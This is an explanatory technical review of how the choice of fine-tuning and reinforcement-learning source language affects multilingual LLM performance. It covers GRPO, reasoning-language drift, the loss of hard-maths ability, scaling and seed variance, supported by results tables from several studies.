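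The models' final layers seem to be what mainly determines the output language. Retraining only those layers of the English-tuned models, on 200 examples per language, raised the share to about 87% for both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. This suggests that the models had learned the task itself well enough from English.

The size of the effect may depend on the training settings, which Rahmati and colleagues kept the same throughout. They note that a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments to the parameters) may reduce the bias towards English but also make the model learn the task less well. The effect could also be smaller for longer answers, since their questions typically required only a name or a few words.

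Even a model that already replies in many languages can lose some of this ability when it is fine-tuned only in English. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) used English examples to train chat versions of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests. The 70-billion-parameter model still replied in the user's language almost always, but the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of doing so fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

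A test that checks only the final answer can miss that a model is replying in the wrong language. In *On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning* (2026), training Qwen3-1.7B on English questions alone raised its average mathematics score by 21.9 points in Korean, to 59.3, and by 11 points in Japanese, to 66.5. Multilingual training gave similar scores, but the English-trained model often wrote in English when the question was in Korean or Japanese. *LinguaMap* (2026) found a larger gap between accuracy and use of the right language in Qwen3-32B, without any single-language fine-tuning. When prompts mixed English with French questions, the model was right 59.6% of the time but replied in French only 7.6% of the time.

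### Other languages help with structured answers too

Adding a second language to the training data can improve task performance as well as reduce language confusion. Dhaliwal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models on mathematics problems and on API calling, in which the model writes a command for another program. They compared training on English alone with training on the same examples in English and one other language. In languages absent from both training sets, the bilingual models did better in 74% of comparisons, with a median gain of 1.6 points in mathematics and 3.4 in API calling. They also did better in English in 75% of comparisons.

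The researchers scored only the final number in mathematics, so replying in the right language can't explain the gain there. But the bilingual models had twice as many training examples, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. This is less of a concern in the title-writing and chat experiments, which kept the total number of examples the same.

These results may seem to contradict those of Kew and colleagues, who found that a second language made little difference in structured tasks. The most likely reason for the difference is that Kew and colleagues fine-tuned on general conversations, while Dhaliwal and colleagues fine-tuned on the tasks themselves, which gave the models something specific to transfer.

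The best evidence on which source languages least often lead a model to reply in the wrong language comes from examples in the prompt rather than fine-tuning. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* tested 15 languages on small models and found that examples in languages with non-Latin scripts caused fewer wrong-language replies than examples in Latin-script languages when the models were tested in other languages. However, the languages that caused the fewest wrong-language replies were not reliably the best sources for task performance. There is no comparably broad test of which language current models write in after being fine-tuned on a single language.

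## Does reinforcement learning change which source language is best?

Reinforcement learning can change how source languages rank, largely because it lets a model choose which language to reason in. In one study, English was the worst of seven source languages. When researchers instead rewarded models for reasoning in English, most source languages gave similar average results. The exception was hard mathematics, where some models that could already reason well lost much of that ability unless the training questions were in English.

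### How the training works

The reinforcement learning studies below all used a form of RLVR called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. Yang and colleagues used 16 answers per question.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Some researchers add a smaller reward for using the right format or language.
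3. The algorithm works out how much better or worse each answer is than the rest of its group. This is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. A limit on each adjustment keeps the training stable.

The usual formula for the third step is

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

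Suppose 2 of 8 answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 8 answers are correct or all 8 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A source language in which the model nearly always fails is therefore a poor choice unless the questions are made easier.

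In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates answers that are normally in the source language. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it writes its own answers, so the source language is only the language of the questions. A model can read a question in German and work out the answer in English. Unless the reward depends on language, a correct answer gets the same reward whichever language the model uses.

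### Seven source languages and two kinds of training

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, compared source languages under SFT and reinforcement learning. They started from the base version of Qwen 2.5 3B, which had no instruction tuning. A larger Qwen model translated English mathematics problems and their solutions into six other languages, and the researchers trained a separate copy of the 3B model for each language and method. They tested the copies on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, in ten languages. The table gives the average accuracy over all ten, and over the three that never served as sources (Thai, Swahili and Bengali):

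| Source language | SFT, ten languages | RL, ten languages | SFT, three languages | RL, three languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31.8 | 31.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| English | 45.2 | 62.7 | 25.7 | 39.3 |
| Chinese | 46.9 | 66.0 | 27.9 | 41.2 |
| Spanish | 47.6 | 69.4 | 29.0 | 46.6 |
| Russian | 46.7 | 69.5 | 28.4 | 47.9 |
| French | 47.0 | 70.7 | 28.4 | 48.5 |
| Japanese | 47.6 | 70.9 | 29.1 | 49.4 |
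| German | 46.3 | 71.5 | 28.3 | 51.5 |

English was the worst source language with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the choice of source mattered much more with reinforcement learning. The spread between sources, measured over the ten languages, was 2.4 points after supervised fine-tuning and 8.8 after reinforcement learning. As a source, German led English by 12.2 points in the three languages that never served as sources.

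Some of this may have nothing to do with transfer, because the English training run may have gone less well than the others. After reinforcement learning, all six other source languages beat English even on the English test, where training on German examples led to 91.0% accuracy and training on English ones to 85.8%. Huang and colleagues tested each model six times but don't report repeating the training, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

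They also compared English, Chinese and German on other tests. MMath500 has harder mathematics problems in six languages, MMLU-ProX-Lite tests general knowledge and reasoning, and MGPQA-D has difficult science questions. The last row of the table repeats the MGSM experiment with a different base model, SmolLM3 3B:

| Test | SFT: English | SFT: Chinese | SFT: German | RL: English | RL: Chinese | RL: German |
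|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMath500 | 46.8 | 39.8 | 30.6 | 55.7 | 61.3 | 61.4 |
| MMLU-ProX-Lite | 22.0 | 19.1 | 12.7 | 32.6 | 36.7 | 34.2 |
| MGPQA-D | 9.8 | 17.7 | 9.6 | 26.2 | 26.9 | 26.2 |
| MGSM, SmolLM3 | 38.6 | 42.3 | 41.8 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 69.9 |

(The Chinese SFT average for MMLU-ProX-Lite comes from the scores in the separate languages, which don't match the printed average of 20.3.)

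On MMath500, English was the best source language for SFT by at least 7 points and the worst for reinforcement learning by almost 6. Huang and colleagues describe the differences between source languages in SFT as small enough to be noise, which is true only of their MGSM results. On MMath500, the spread between source languages was larger with SFT than with reinforcement learning.

Translation probably explains part of the reversal. SFT trains models to imitate whole translated solutions, including any errors, whereas reinforcement learning uses only the translated question and a final answer, which is often just a number.

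The SmolLM3 results support the finding that English is a relatively poor source for reinforcement learning. But English also trailed Chinese and German by more than 3 points after SFT, so its disadvantage in that model wasn't specific to reinforcement learning. The similar results on MGPQA-D provide little evidence about source languages, because all three models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

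### Which language does the model reason in?

Huang and colleagues suggest that models trained on Chinese or German do better because they drift into other languages while reasoning. To test this, they trained further versions with an instruction to use the language of the question and a reward for doing so. The MMath500 results were:

| Reinforcement learning on | Chinese questions answered in Chinese | German questions answered in German | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in the other five languages |
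|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.0% | 96.2% | 62.7 | 54.2 |
| Chinese | 0.0% | 0.0% | 63.3 | 60.9 |
| German | 4.8% | 0.0% | 62.8 | 61.2 |
| Chinese, with language reward | 99.8% | 98.9% | 62.9 | 52.1 |
| German, with language reward | 99.8% | 99.9% | 62.4 | 49.9 |

All five models did about equally well in English. They differed only in the other languages, where the models that stopped reasoning in the language of the question did much better. When the Chinese- and German-trained models had to reason in the language of the question, they did slightly worse than the English-trained model.

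The advantage of German training questions over English ones more likely comes from the model learning to stop reasoning in German than from it learning more mathematics. Qwen reasons better in English, so attempts that switch to English earn more rewards, and training makes switching more common. Training on English questions does not encourage this switch. The published example fits this explanation, because the German-trained model answers a German question in English, with only a few German words.

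The language reward is an imperfect test because it made up half of the total reward, which left less weight on getting the answer right. However, the instruction alone, with no change to the reward, lowered the Chinese-trained model's average accuracy from 61.3% to 53.7%. The same instruction hardly affected the German-trained model's accuracy, but it also didn't get the model to answer German questions in German.

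The source language also had more effect on how reliably the models solved problems than on which problems they could solve. Given six attempts at each problem, the English-trained model solved 76.3% of the problems at least once and the German-trained model solved 78.2%, a gap of 1.9 points. With a single attempt, the gap was 5.7 points.

Huang and colleagues offer two other explanations, which are less convincing. One is that German's complex grammar encourages more general reasoning, but training on French or Japanese worked almost as well on MGSM. The other is that training on German changes the model's internal representations less. By their main measure, English training moved the representations by 2.26 units and German training by 1.75. But German training with the language reward also moved them less than English training did, by 1.91 units, and the resulting model was less accurate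 than the English-trained one.

Another experiment suggests that much of reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT comes from the answers the model learns from. The researchers collected correct answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning on German questions, then used them for SFT. Average MGSM accuracy reached 66.8%, compared with 46.3% for SFT on translated solutions and 71.5% for reinforcement learning. The collected answers were probably mostly in English too, so this version of SFT may have taught the same switch between languages.

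Yang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 problems, either in English or in Chinese. They rewarded the model for answering in the right language and told it at test time to reason in the language of the question. Across the nine test languages other than English and Chinese, average accuracy was 51.6% with English training and 52.1% with Chinese. The difference between the two source languages almost disappeared when both models had to reason in the same language.

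When tested without the instruction, the English-trained model answered in a language other than that of the question 76% of the time, and its average accuracy rose from 54.2% to 57.8%. Training on English questions can therefore also produce a model that drifts from the question's language. Whether it does probably depends on the starting model and the prompts used in training.

### English reasoning examples without reinforcement learning

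A model doesn't need reinforcement learning to reason in English about questions in other languages. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) studied Qwen 2.5 models after SFT on just 1,000 English problems with long worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on MGSM rose from 70.9% to 81.0% over 11 languages, and its accuracy in Swahili rose from 40.4% to 57.2%.

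The model reasoned almost entirely in English. For each of the four languages that the researchers examined, at least 92.5% of the sentences in its reasoning were purely English. Most of the rest quoted a phrase from the question and explained it in English. For example, the model quoted a Japanese phrase about white fibre, worked out that it meant half the amount of blue fibre, and continued the calculation in English.

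The researchers then used prompts to make the model reason in the language of the question. Accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 89.0% in seven languages with plenty of training data, but from 73.9% to 65.4% in Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai.

A model that reasons in English still has to understand the question, which may be in another language. Yong and colleagues tested every combination of question language and reasoning language. The model solved 84.0% of English questions when it reasoned in Swahili, but only 59.6% of Swahili questions when it reasoned in English. It seems to have had more trouble understanding questions in Swahili than reasoning in Swahili.

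This study didn't compare source languages, so it can't show whether 1,000 German or Chinese examples would have worked as well. It also doesn't show that SFT on English always transfers. Yang and colleagues trained one model on the same 1,000 English problems using either SFT or reinforcement learning. SFT left average accuracy almost unchanged at 50.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 54.2%. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, SFT lowered the average from 27.4% to 22.1%. Their tests required the model to reason in the language of the question, so it couldn't benefit from reasoning in English.

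### Eleven source languages and nine models

Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison, in *GRPO Beyond English*. They trained nine Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, separately in each of 11 languages. A program generated the training puzzles, which included mazes, arithmetic problems and small sudokus. Each puzzle type became harder once the model solved more than 70% of recent attempts, so a model weak in Swahili could start with Swahili puzzles it had some chance of solving.

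One version of the training gave correct answers a bonus if their reasoning was in English, and the other gave the bonus if it was in the language of the question. The researchers used the second version only when the original model already reasoned in that language at least 2.5% of the time, because training can't reward behavior that never occurs.

With the English reward, the source languages produced surprisingly similar gains. On puzzle types that were in the training data, Spanish and Russian raised scores by about 23 points, English by 21, Swahili by 19, and the other seven sources by about 22. These figures are averages over the nine models and exclude each source's effect on its own language. English was not the best outside source for any language. On puzzle types that were not in the training data, the gains ranged from 7.2 points with Swahili to 8.9 with Thai, and English was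 above the middle at 8.4.

Transfer was especially strong between some pairs of languages. Training on Spanish puzzles raised French scores by 24.6 points, almost as much as the 25.6 points from training on French puzzles. But Swahili scores rose by 32.2 points with training in Swahili, compared with 20.5 for the next best source, Telugu, and 17.3 for English.

Much of the benefit of training in the target language may come from learning how a particular puzzle is worded in that language, because the program builds its puzzles from templates. The advantage of Swahili training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning transfers poorly to Swahili. Nearly all of that advantage disappeared on new puzzle types, where Swahili training raised Swahili scores by 7.4 points and Bengali training raised them by 6.6. Across all 11 languages, training in the target language beat training in another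 language by an average of 6.2 points on familiar puzzles but only 0.9 on new ones.

### How much does the reward for English reasoning matter?

Reasoning in English gave better results on average than reasoning in the language of the question. In the languages used for training, the advantage ranged from 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. It was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese.

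The reward also affected how much the source language mattered. The table shows how many points the base version of Qwen 3 4B gained on easy mathematics, averaged over 18 test languages:

| Source language | Rewarded for reasoning in English | Rewarded for reasoning in the source language |
|---|---|---|
| German | 64.5 | 62.9 |
| Spanish | 64.6 | 62.7 |
| French | 64.6 | 62.5 |
| Russian | 64.9 | 61.9 |
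| Thai | 65.3 | 60.1 |
| Bengali | 64.7 | 58.8 |
| Swahili | 64.2 | 57.8 |
| Telugu | 64.3 | 53.7 |

The spread between source languages was 1.1 points when the model reasoned in English and 9.2 points when it reasoned in the source language. Training on English questions gave a gain of 64.3 points, which was neither better nor worse than training on questions in the other languages. The other two Qwen 3 base models also had a much smaller spread with the English reward when tested on a mixture of new puzzles and mathematics.

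Two failed runs strengthen the case. When Dobler and colleagues trained the same model on Chinese or Japanese questions, the reward for reasoning in English didn't work, and the model kept reasoning in Chinese or Japanese. It gained 60.2 and 59.1 points, clearly less than every model that learned to reason in English.

The language the models reasoned in probably explains much of the disagreement with Huang and colleagues, who found English up to 9 points behind the best source. Their English-trained model reasoned in the language of the question, while the Chinese- and German-trained models did not. Dobler and colleagues removed most of that difference by rewarding English reasoning for every source. Models trained with this reward in one language reasoned in English about 90% of the time when tested in other languages.

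In both studies, every source language improved average results in other languages on the main tests, English was rarely the best source, and making a model reason in the language of the question usually lowered accuracy. The studies used different models and training problems, and Dobler and colleagues trained each model only once per setting. Small differences between individual languages in either study could easily be due to chance.

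### Adding a second language

Yang and colleagues found that adding Russian translations to English problems raised average accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9% when they told the model to reason in the language of the question. When they removed that instruction, the difference shrank to 0.6 points, with the English-only model scoring 57.8% and the English–Russian model 58.4%. However, the English–Russian model answered in the language of the question more than 99% of the time, while the English-only model usually did not.

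The second language therefore mainly helped the model reason better in languages other than English. This matters if users want to read the reasoning, or if a developer requires it to be in their language. If only the final answer matters, English questions alone may work almost as well.

The choice of starting language hardly affected the result. Adding Russian to Chinese problems raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 58.1%, about the same as adding Russian to English problems. Bengali, German and Chinese also worked well as the added language. With eight languages, accuracy reached 59.5%, so the first added language provided about 70% of the total gain.

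The advantage over extra English data was smaller with three languages. Training on 1,000 problems in each of English, Russian and French gave 58.4%, compared with 57.1% for 3,000 English problems. The extra languages helped more in the model's weakest languages, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, where the average rose from 29.5% with English alone to 36.3% with two languages and 40.5% with eight. Accuracy in English fell slightly, from 79.2% to 76.6%.

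Dobler and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of all 11 languages, without increasing the total amount of training. On familiar puzzles, Qwen 3 base models trained on the mixture scored on average only 0.3 points lower than those trained on the best outside source for each target. A developer who needs one model for many languages would lose very little by using the mixture.

### Training without English can damage hard mathematics

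The source language can have a much larger effect than average gains on the training tasks suggest. Dobler and colleagues found this when they tested their models on the three harder levels of PolyMath, a mathematics test in 18 languages.

The problem was worst in the three Qwen 3 models that had already been trained to reason before the experiment. Averaged over these models and all 18 test languages, accuracy on hard mathematics fell by 3.5 points after training on English puzzles, 11.7 on Spanish, 16.2 on German and 23.3 on Telugu. These models were trained with the English reward, so a reward for reasoning in a weaker language can't explain the losses.

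For example, after training on Telugu puzzles, Qwen 3 8B scored 3.2 points higher on the same types of puzzle in English but 38.9 points lower on hard mathematics in English. After training on English puzzles, it gained 11.0 points on the puzzles and lost 6.8 on hard mathematics. A developer who tested only the puzzles would see that both source languages helped but miss most of the difference between them.

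This is a loss of existing ability rather than a failure to transfer a new one. The base version of Qwen 3 4B, which started with little ability in hard mathematics and so had much less to lose, gained 14.8 points from training on Telugu puzzles and 14.3 from training on English ones.

It is less clear why English questions protect the models. Training on English puzzles may keep the model practised at answering English questions with long English solutions, while training in another language may change this behaviour without testing it. Dobler and colleagues also left out a common penalty for moving too far from the original model, which they note could have reduced the damage but might also have reduced the gains.

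Rewarding the model for reasoning in the language of the puzzles can make the losses worse. When Qwen 3 8B trained on German puzzles, its score on hard mathematics fell by 12.7 points with the English reward and 22.7 with the reward for German reasoning. With Russian puzzles, the corresponding losses were 17.4 and 26.4 points.

Mixing English with other languages did not prevent a large loss on hard mathematics. After training on 11 languages, including English, the three Qwen 3 models lost an average of 14.7 points, about four times as much as after training on English alone.

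Training could also hurt performance on the new puzzles that involved English words, such as sorting them or spelling them backwards. After training in Swahili, Qwen 3 4B lost 19.2 points on these puzzles when the instructions were in English, but gained 6.6 when they were in Swahili. Large losses on the word puzzles occurred only after training in Swahili or Telugu, whereas losses in hard mathematics were much more widespread.

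## Do the differences between source languages shrink as models grow?

The differences shrink in some experiments but not in others. The clearest pattern is that very weak source languages catch up in larger models. Among source languages that already work well, the differences show little sign of shrinking. Many results that seem to show shrinking differences measure something else, such as how well a model fine-tuned in English does in other languages.

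The best evidence that the differences shrink is still Ye and colleagues' comparison of LLaMA models. The spread between source languages fell from 21.4 to 12.2 points as the model grew from 6.7 to 32.5 billion parameters, because Thai, Swahili and Urdu became much better sources.

### Source spread in three sizes of Qwen 3

Dobler and colleagues provide a second direct test. They applied the same reinforcement learning to base versions of Qwen 3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and their tables contain enough scores to calculate the spread across source languages at each size. The figures below are average gains, in points, on tasks outside the training data, with new puzzles, easy mathematics and hard mathematics weighted equally. The training rewarded the models for reasoning in English.

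| Model | Weakest source | Strongest source | Source spread, all 11 target languages | Source spread, without the two sources' own languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | English, 21.2 | Japanese, 22.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Swahili, 29.4 | Thai, 31.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | English, 28.0 | Swahili, 29.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The last column compares the weakest and strongest source languages on the nine target languages other than those two. This excludes scores that involved no transfer and keeps the targets the same for both sources. The 4B row leaves out Chinese and Japanese as sources because the reward for English reasoning didn't work in those two runs.

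The differences between source languages did not shrink as the models grew. This is only weak evidence against the claim that source language matters less in larger models, because the differences were already very small in the 1.7B model. The ranking of the languages also changed with model size. Swahili was the weakest source for the 4B model and the strongest for the 8B model, which would be strange if the differences reflected lasting properties of the languages. If they are mostly chance, we shouldn't expect a larger model to reduce them.

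The same models differed more when the training rewarded them for reasoning in the language of the question. These average gains cover the same tasks and include each source's own language:

| Source language | Qwen 3 1.7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 20.6 | 25.6 |
| French | 20.0 | 24.9 |
| Chinese | 19.9 | 25.3 |
| German | 19.9 | 26.6 |
| Russian | 19.8 | 25.1 |
| Japanese | 19.4 | 25.3 |
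| Thai | 18.5 | 24.3 |
| Bengali | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Swahili | 16.2 | 19.9 |
| Telugu | 15.8 | 24.8 |

Here the spread between source languages grew from 4.8 points in the 1.7B model to 6.7 in the 8B model, but without Swahili it fell from 4.8 to 2.3. Telugu and Bengali were far behind Spanish in the 1.7B model and almost level with it in the 8B model, while Swahili improved much less.

As in the LLaMA results, the differences narrowed mostly because weak source languages caught up, and they did so at different model sizes. The spread between the best and worst source can therefore widen or narrow as models grow, depending on whether the slowest language has caught up yet.

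### The order of languages in small encoders

Experiments on encoders, an older kind of model, provide some evidence that the ranking of source languages can persist as models grow. In *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer Learning with Multiple Source and Target Languages*, Ngo and Nguyen (2024) studied two information extraction tasks. The first was to find and classify the word that describes an event, in eight languages, and the second was to identify the relation between two people, places or things, in 14 languages. They fine-tuned three encoders of different sizes (MiniLM and the base and large versions of XLM-R) on each language and tested them on the others.

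The languages ranked in the same order by transfer score at all three model sizes. Ngo and Nguyen were also surprised that the scores did not rise in proportion to the number of parameters.

The spread between source languages can shrink even if their order stays the same. For example, three languages could score 60, 50 and 40 in a small model and 82, 81 and 80 in a large one, which would reduce the spread from 20 points to 2.

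The uneven sizes of the training sets could also explain the stable order. Ngo and Nguyen deliberately kept the original datasets, in which Italian has 19.71% of the relation examples and Ukrainian has 0.26%. English has nearly 40% of the event examples, while Japanese has 4.5%. A language with few examples will tend to be a poor source in a model of any size, so the result is weak evidence that the languages would keep their order if their training sets were the same size.

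### Larger models can need less data in other languages

*A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* covers the largest models in this group of studies, but it addresses a different question. The researchers fine-tuned the 7B and 35B base versions of Aya 23, a multilingual model family from Cohere. They started with 10,000 English examples and added between 100 and 5,000 examples in each of Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. They tested the models in those five languages and in Arabic, Korean and Portuguese.

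This measures how much a model gains from training on other languages in addition to English. No model was trained on Spanish alone or Japanese alone, so it doesn't measure how much results differ between source languages.

There were three tasks. GPT-4o rated answers to general instructions from 1 to 5, with an automatic 1 for answers in the wrong language. The mathematics test was MGSM, and the researchers scored summaries of news articles with ROUGE-L. They trained some models on one task at a time and others on all three together. The table shows averages over the eight languages, with ROUGE-L multiplied by 100:

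| Training | Task | 7B, English only | 7B, best mixture | 35B, English only | 35B, best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | Instructions | 3.64 | 3.88 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| | Mathematics | 25 | 41 | 62 | 66 |
| | Summaries | 25 | 27 | 29 | 29 |
| Three tasks together | Instructions | 3.71 | 3.88 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| | Mathematics | 23 | 34 | 59 | 69 |
| | Summaries | 25 | 27 | 28 | 30 |

In the single-task experiments, adding other languages helped the larger model less. It raised the 7B model's mathematics score by 16 points and the 35B model's by 4. The gain in instruction following fell from 0.24 to 0.08, and the gain in summarisation disappeared.

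The difference between the two model sizes almost disappeared when the models learned all three tasks together. The 35B model then gained 0.23 in instruction following, slightly more than the 7B model's 0.17, and the gains in mathematics were 10 and 11 points. So a larger model doesn't always do well across languages when it is trained only on English examples.

Spanish accounted for more than half of the 35B model's 10-point gain in mathematics from adding other languages. After training on the three tasks in English, the model solved only 27% of the problems in Spanish, compared with 63% in French and 68% in Portuguese. A model this good at Portuguese mathematics could probably do the same problems in Spanish, so the low Spanish score may have come from the way it wrote its answers.

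A small amount of other data was often enough. In the three-task experiments, the 35B model gained 0.23 in instruction following, and 0.13 of that came from the first 100 examples per language and task.

### The gap between languages with and without examples

The same study is a main source for the claim that the gap between seen and unseen languages is smaller in larger models. Its single-task experiments compared the four added languages with Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, which never had any training examples. In the 35B model, the gap was minimal for instruction following and mathematics, but for summarisation it was about as large as in the 7B model.

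Some of this gap has nothing to do with seeing examples. When the model learns only from English, all seven of the other languages are unseen, yet the two groups can still have different scores because some languages are harder for the model. The published scores make it possible to compare this initial gap with the average gap across the seven mixtures that included other languages:

| Task | Model | Gap after English examples only | Average gap after adding four languages |
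|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (rating) | 7B | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| | 35B | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Mathematics (points) | 7B | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| | 35B | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Summaries (ROUGE-L × 100) | 7B | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| | 35B | 4.9 | 4.7 |

For instruction following, almost all of the narrowing was already present when the models had been fine-tuned only on English. The larger model performed more evenly across these seven languages. This can't be because it was better at transferring what it learned from Spanish or Japanese examples, since it hadn't been fine-tuned on any.

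The mathematics results fit the claim better. Adding four languages widened the 7B model's gap by 4.5 points, because those languages gained more than the unseen ones, but it did not widen the 35B model's gap. However, the larger model improved so little in any language that it had hardly any improvement to transfer.

Dobler and colleagues also report scores separately for the training language and for other languages. With the reward for English reasoning, the gaps between the two are too small to show a trend across model sizes. In easy mathematics, the gap was 1.0 point for the 1.7B base model, 1.1 for the 4B model and 0.6 for the 8B model. In hard mathematics, it was at most 0.1 at every size.

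The gaps in hard mathematics were larger in the Qwen 3 models that already had reasoning training, at 1.3, 4.0 and 3.1 points in order of increasing model size. All of these models lost ability during the experiment. The two larger ones started with more ability and lost more of it in other languages than in the training language. A larger model can therefore have a wider gap between seen and unseen languages when fine-tuning damages existing skills.

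### The gap to English

A fourth quantity, the gap to English, is the difference between a model's score in English and its average score in other languages. This gap did shrink with model size in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*. After single-task training on English mathematics, the 7B model solved 50% of the problems in English and an average of 22% in the seven other languages. The 35B model solved 76% in English and an average of 60% in the others, so the gap fell from 28 points to 16. In instruction following, it fell from 0.63 to 0.36.

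This is good news for developers who have only English data. But we can't tell from these runs how the choice of source language affects the gap, because English was the only source language used. German examples might have left a smaller, larger or equal gap.

### Transfer during pretraining

A model can also transfer what it learns from one language to another during pretraining. The largest study of this, *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), covers 774 training experiments on models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters, using web text in more than 400 languages.

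To measure transfer from one language to another, they trained one model on the target language alone and a second model on equal amounts of the source and target languages. They then compared how many tokens each model needed to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error in the target language:

transfer score = 2 − (tokens the two-language model needed) ÷ (tokens the one-language model needed)

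Suppose a model trained only on French reaches a certain loss after 42 billion tokens. If a model trained on English and French needs 84 billion tokens to reach the same loss, half of them French, the score is 0 because the English text has neither helped nor hurt. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5, and if it needs 105 billion, the score is −0.5.

Longpre and colleagues found that transfer scores rose steadily with model size but fell as training went on. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so these two effects can partly cancel out.

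Transfer scores can rise with model size without the differences between source languages shrinking. In the models with 2 billion parameters, the average score was −0.23 for languages that shared a script and −0.39 for languages that didn't. If a larger model raised both averages by 0.2, transfer would improve for both groups, but the difference between them would still be 0.16.

The study also measured how much a model's predictions suffer when it has to learn more languages. Its formula for the loss in one language is

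loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 ÷ N^α + B × K^−0.04 ÷ D^β

where K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens in that language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. The second term represents the cost of having too few parameters. The third represents the cost of having too little text, and it falls slightly as K grows because the languages help one another.

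Going from 1 language to 16 multiplies the second term by 16^0.11, or about 1.36, at every model size. The term itself gets smaller as the model grows, so the loss added by the extra languages shrinks in absolute terms but stays at 36% of the single-language term.

These results concern a different kind of transfer from the rest of this research. The model sees text in the target language throughout training, and it is evaluated on how well it predicts text rather than on a task. The results make it plausible that larger models share more between languages, but they can't show whether the choice of fine-tuning language matters less in those models.

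### The ceiling effect

The difference between absolute and relative measures matters for fine-tuning too. A strong model leaves little room for any source language to do better than another. Suppose that German examples work better than English ones in both a small model and a large one:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Score before fine-tuning | 40 | 80 |
| Headroom | 60 | 20 |
| Score after German examples | 70 | 90 |
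| Score after English examples | 58 | 86 |
| Source spread | 12 | 4 |
| Source spread as a share of headroom | 20% | 20% |

The spread between source languages falls by two thirds in points, but in both models German examples close half of the headroom and English examples close 30%. At both sizes, the model fine-tuned on English makes 40% more mistakes than the one fine-tuned on German (42 compared with 30, and 14 compared with 10). In this example, the larger model is better at the task, but German's relative advantage is unchanged.

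Similarly, in one of Ye and colleagues' tests, XCOPA, the gap between the best and worst source languages fell from 4.3 points in LLaMA 13B to 2.1 in LLaMA 32.5B. Yet the worst source led to about 18% more mistakes than the best at both sizes (error rates of 27.7% and 23.4% in the smaller model, and 13.6% and 11.5% in the larger). The test was too small to measure these ratios precisely, but it shows how easily the source language can seem unimportant in a strong model because the model makes fewer mistakes overall.

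The ceiling on scores explains only part of the decline in Aya's single-task gains from adding other languages. In mathematics, the gain fell by three quarters, from 16 points to 4, but only by about half as a share of the distance between the English-only score and 100%, from about 21% to 11%. In instruction following, the gain fell from 18% to 11% of the distance to the top rating.

A test can also be too hard to reveal differences. In Dobler and colleagues' study, Gemma 3 1B scored 2.4% on hard mathematics both in the training language and in other languages. The gap between seen and unseen languages was zero because training had not improved the model's scores. On a test like this, the differences between source languages could grow as models improve, then shrink as scores approach the maximum.

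The best way to avoid both problems is to choose tests on which every model scores well above chance and well below the maximum. If that isn't possible, researchers should report error rates, or differences as a share of the remaining headroom, alongside differences in points. Points are most useful to a developer who wants to know how much accuracy depends on the choice of source language. Relative measures are better for finding out whether a larger model really treats source languages more alike.

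### How much of the spread is chance?

Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same examples can give different results, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. Researchers control these choices with a number called a random seed. Training with several seeds shows how much the scores vary by chance.

Zero-shot transfer is especially prone to this variation. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (Wu, 2022) describes it as an under-specified problem because the training examples don't determine what the model should do in the target language. Wu fine-tuned one copy of a model on the source language and another on both the source and target languages, then gradually shifted the parameters from the first copy's values to the second's. Across eight language pairs and four tasks, performance stayed high in the source language but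 started low in the target language and rose steadily.

Many versions of the model thus performed about equally well in the source language but very differently in the target language. Training on source examples alone does little to favor one version over another.

Chance variation affects source spread more than an average, because the spread depends on the two most extreme results. If all source languages were equally good and their average scores varied randomly on a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected spread would be about 1.7σ for three sources, 3.2σ for 11 and 3.5σ for 15. With 11 sources and a standard deviation of half a point, that is about 1.6 points.

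That is about as large as the spread in the Qwen 3 models rewarded for reasoning in English. Dobler and colleagues used a single seed, so the true standard deviation is unknown, but half a point would not be surprising. Chance could explain the whole spread at all three sizes, but it is much less likely to explain Swahili's deficit of about 5 points in the 8B model that reasoned in the language of the question.

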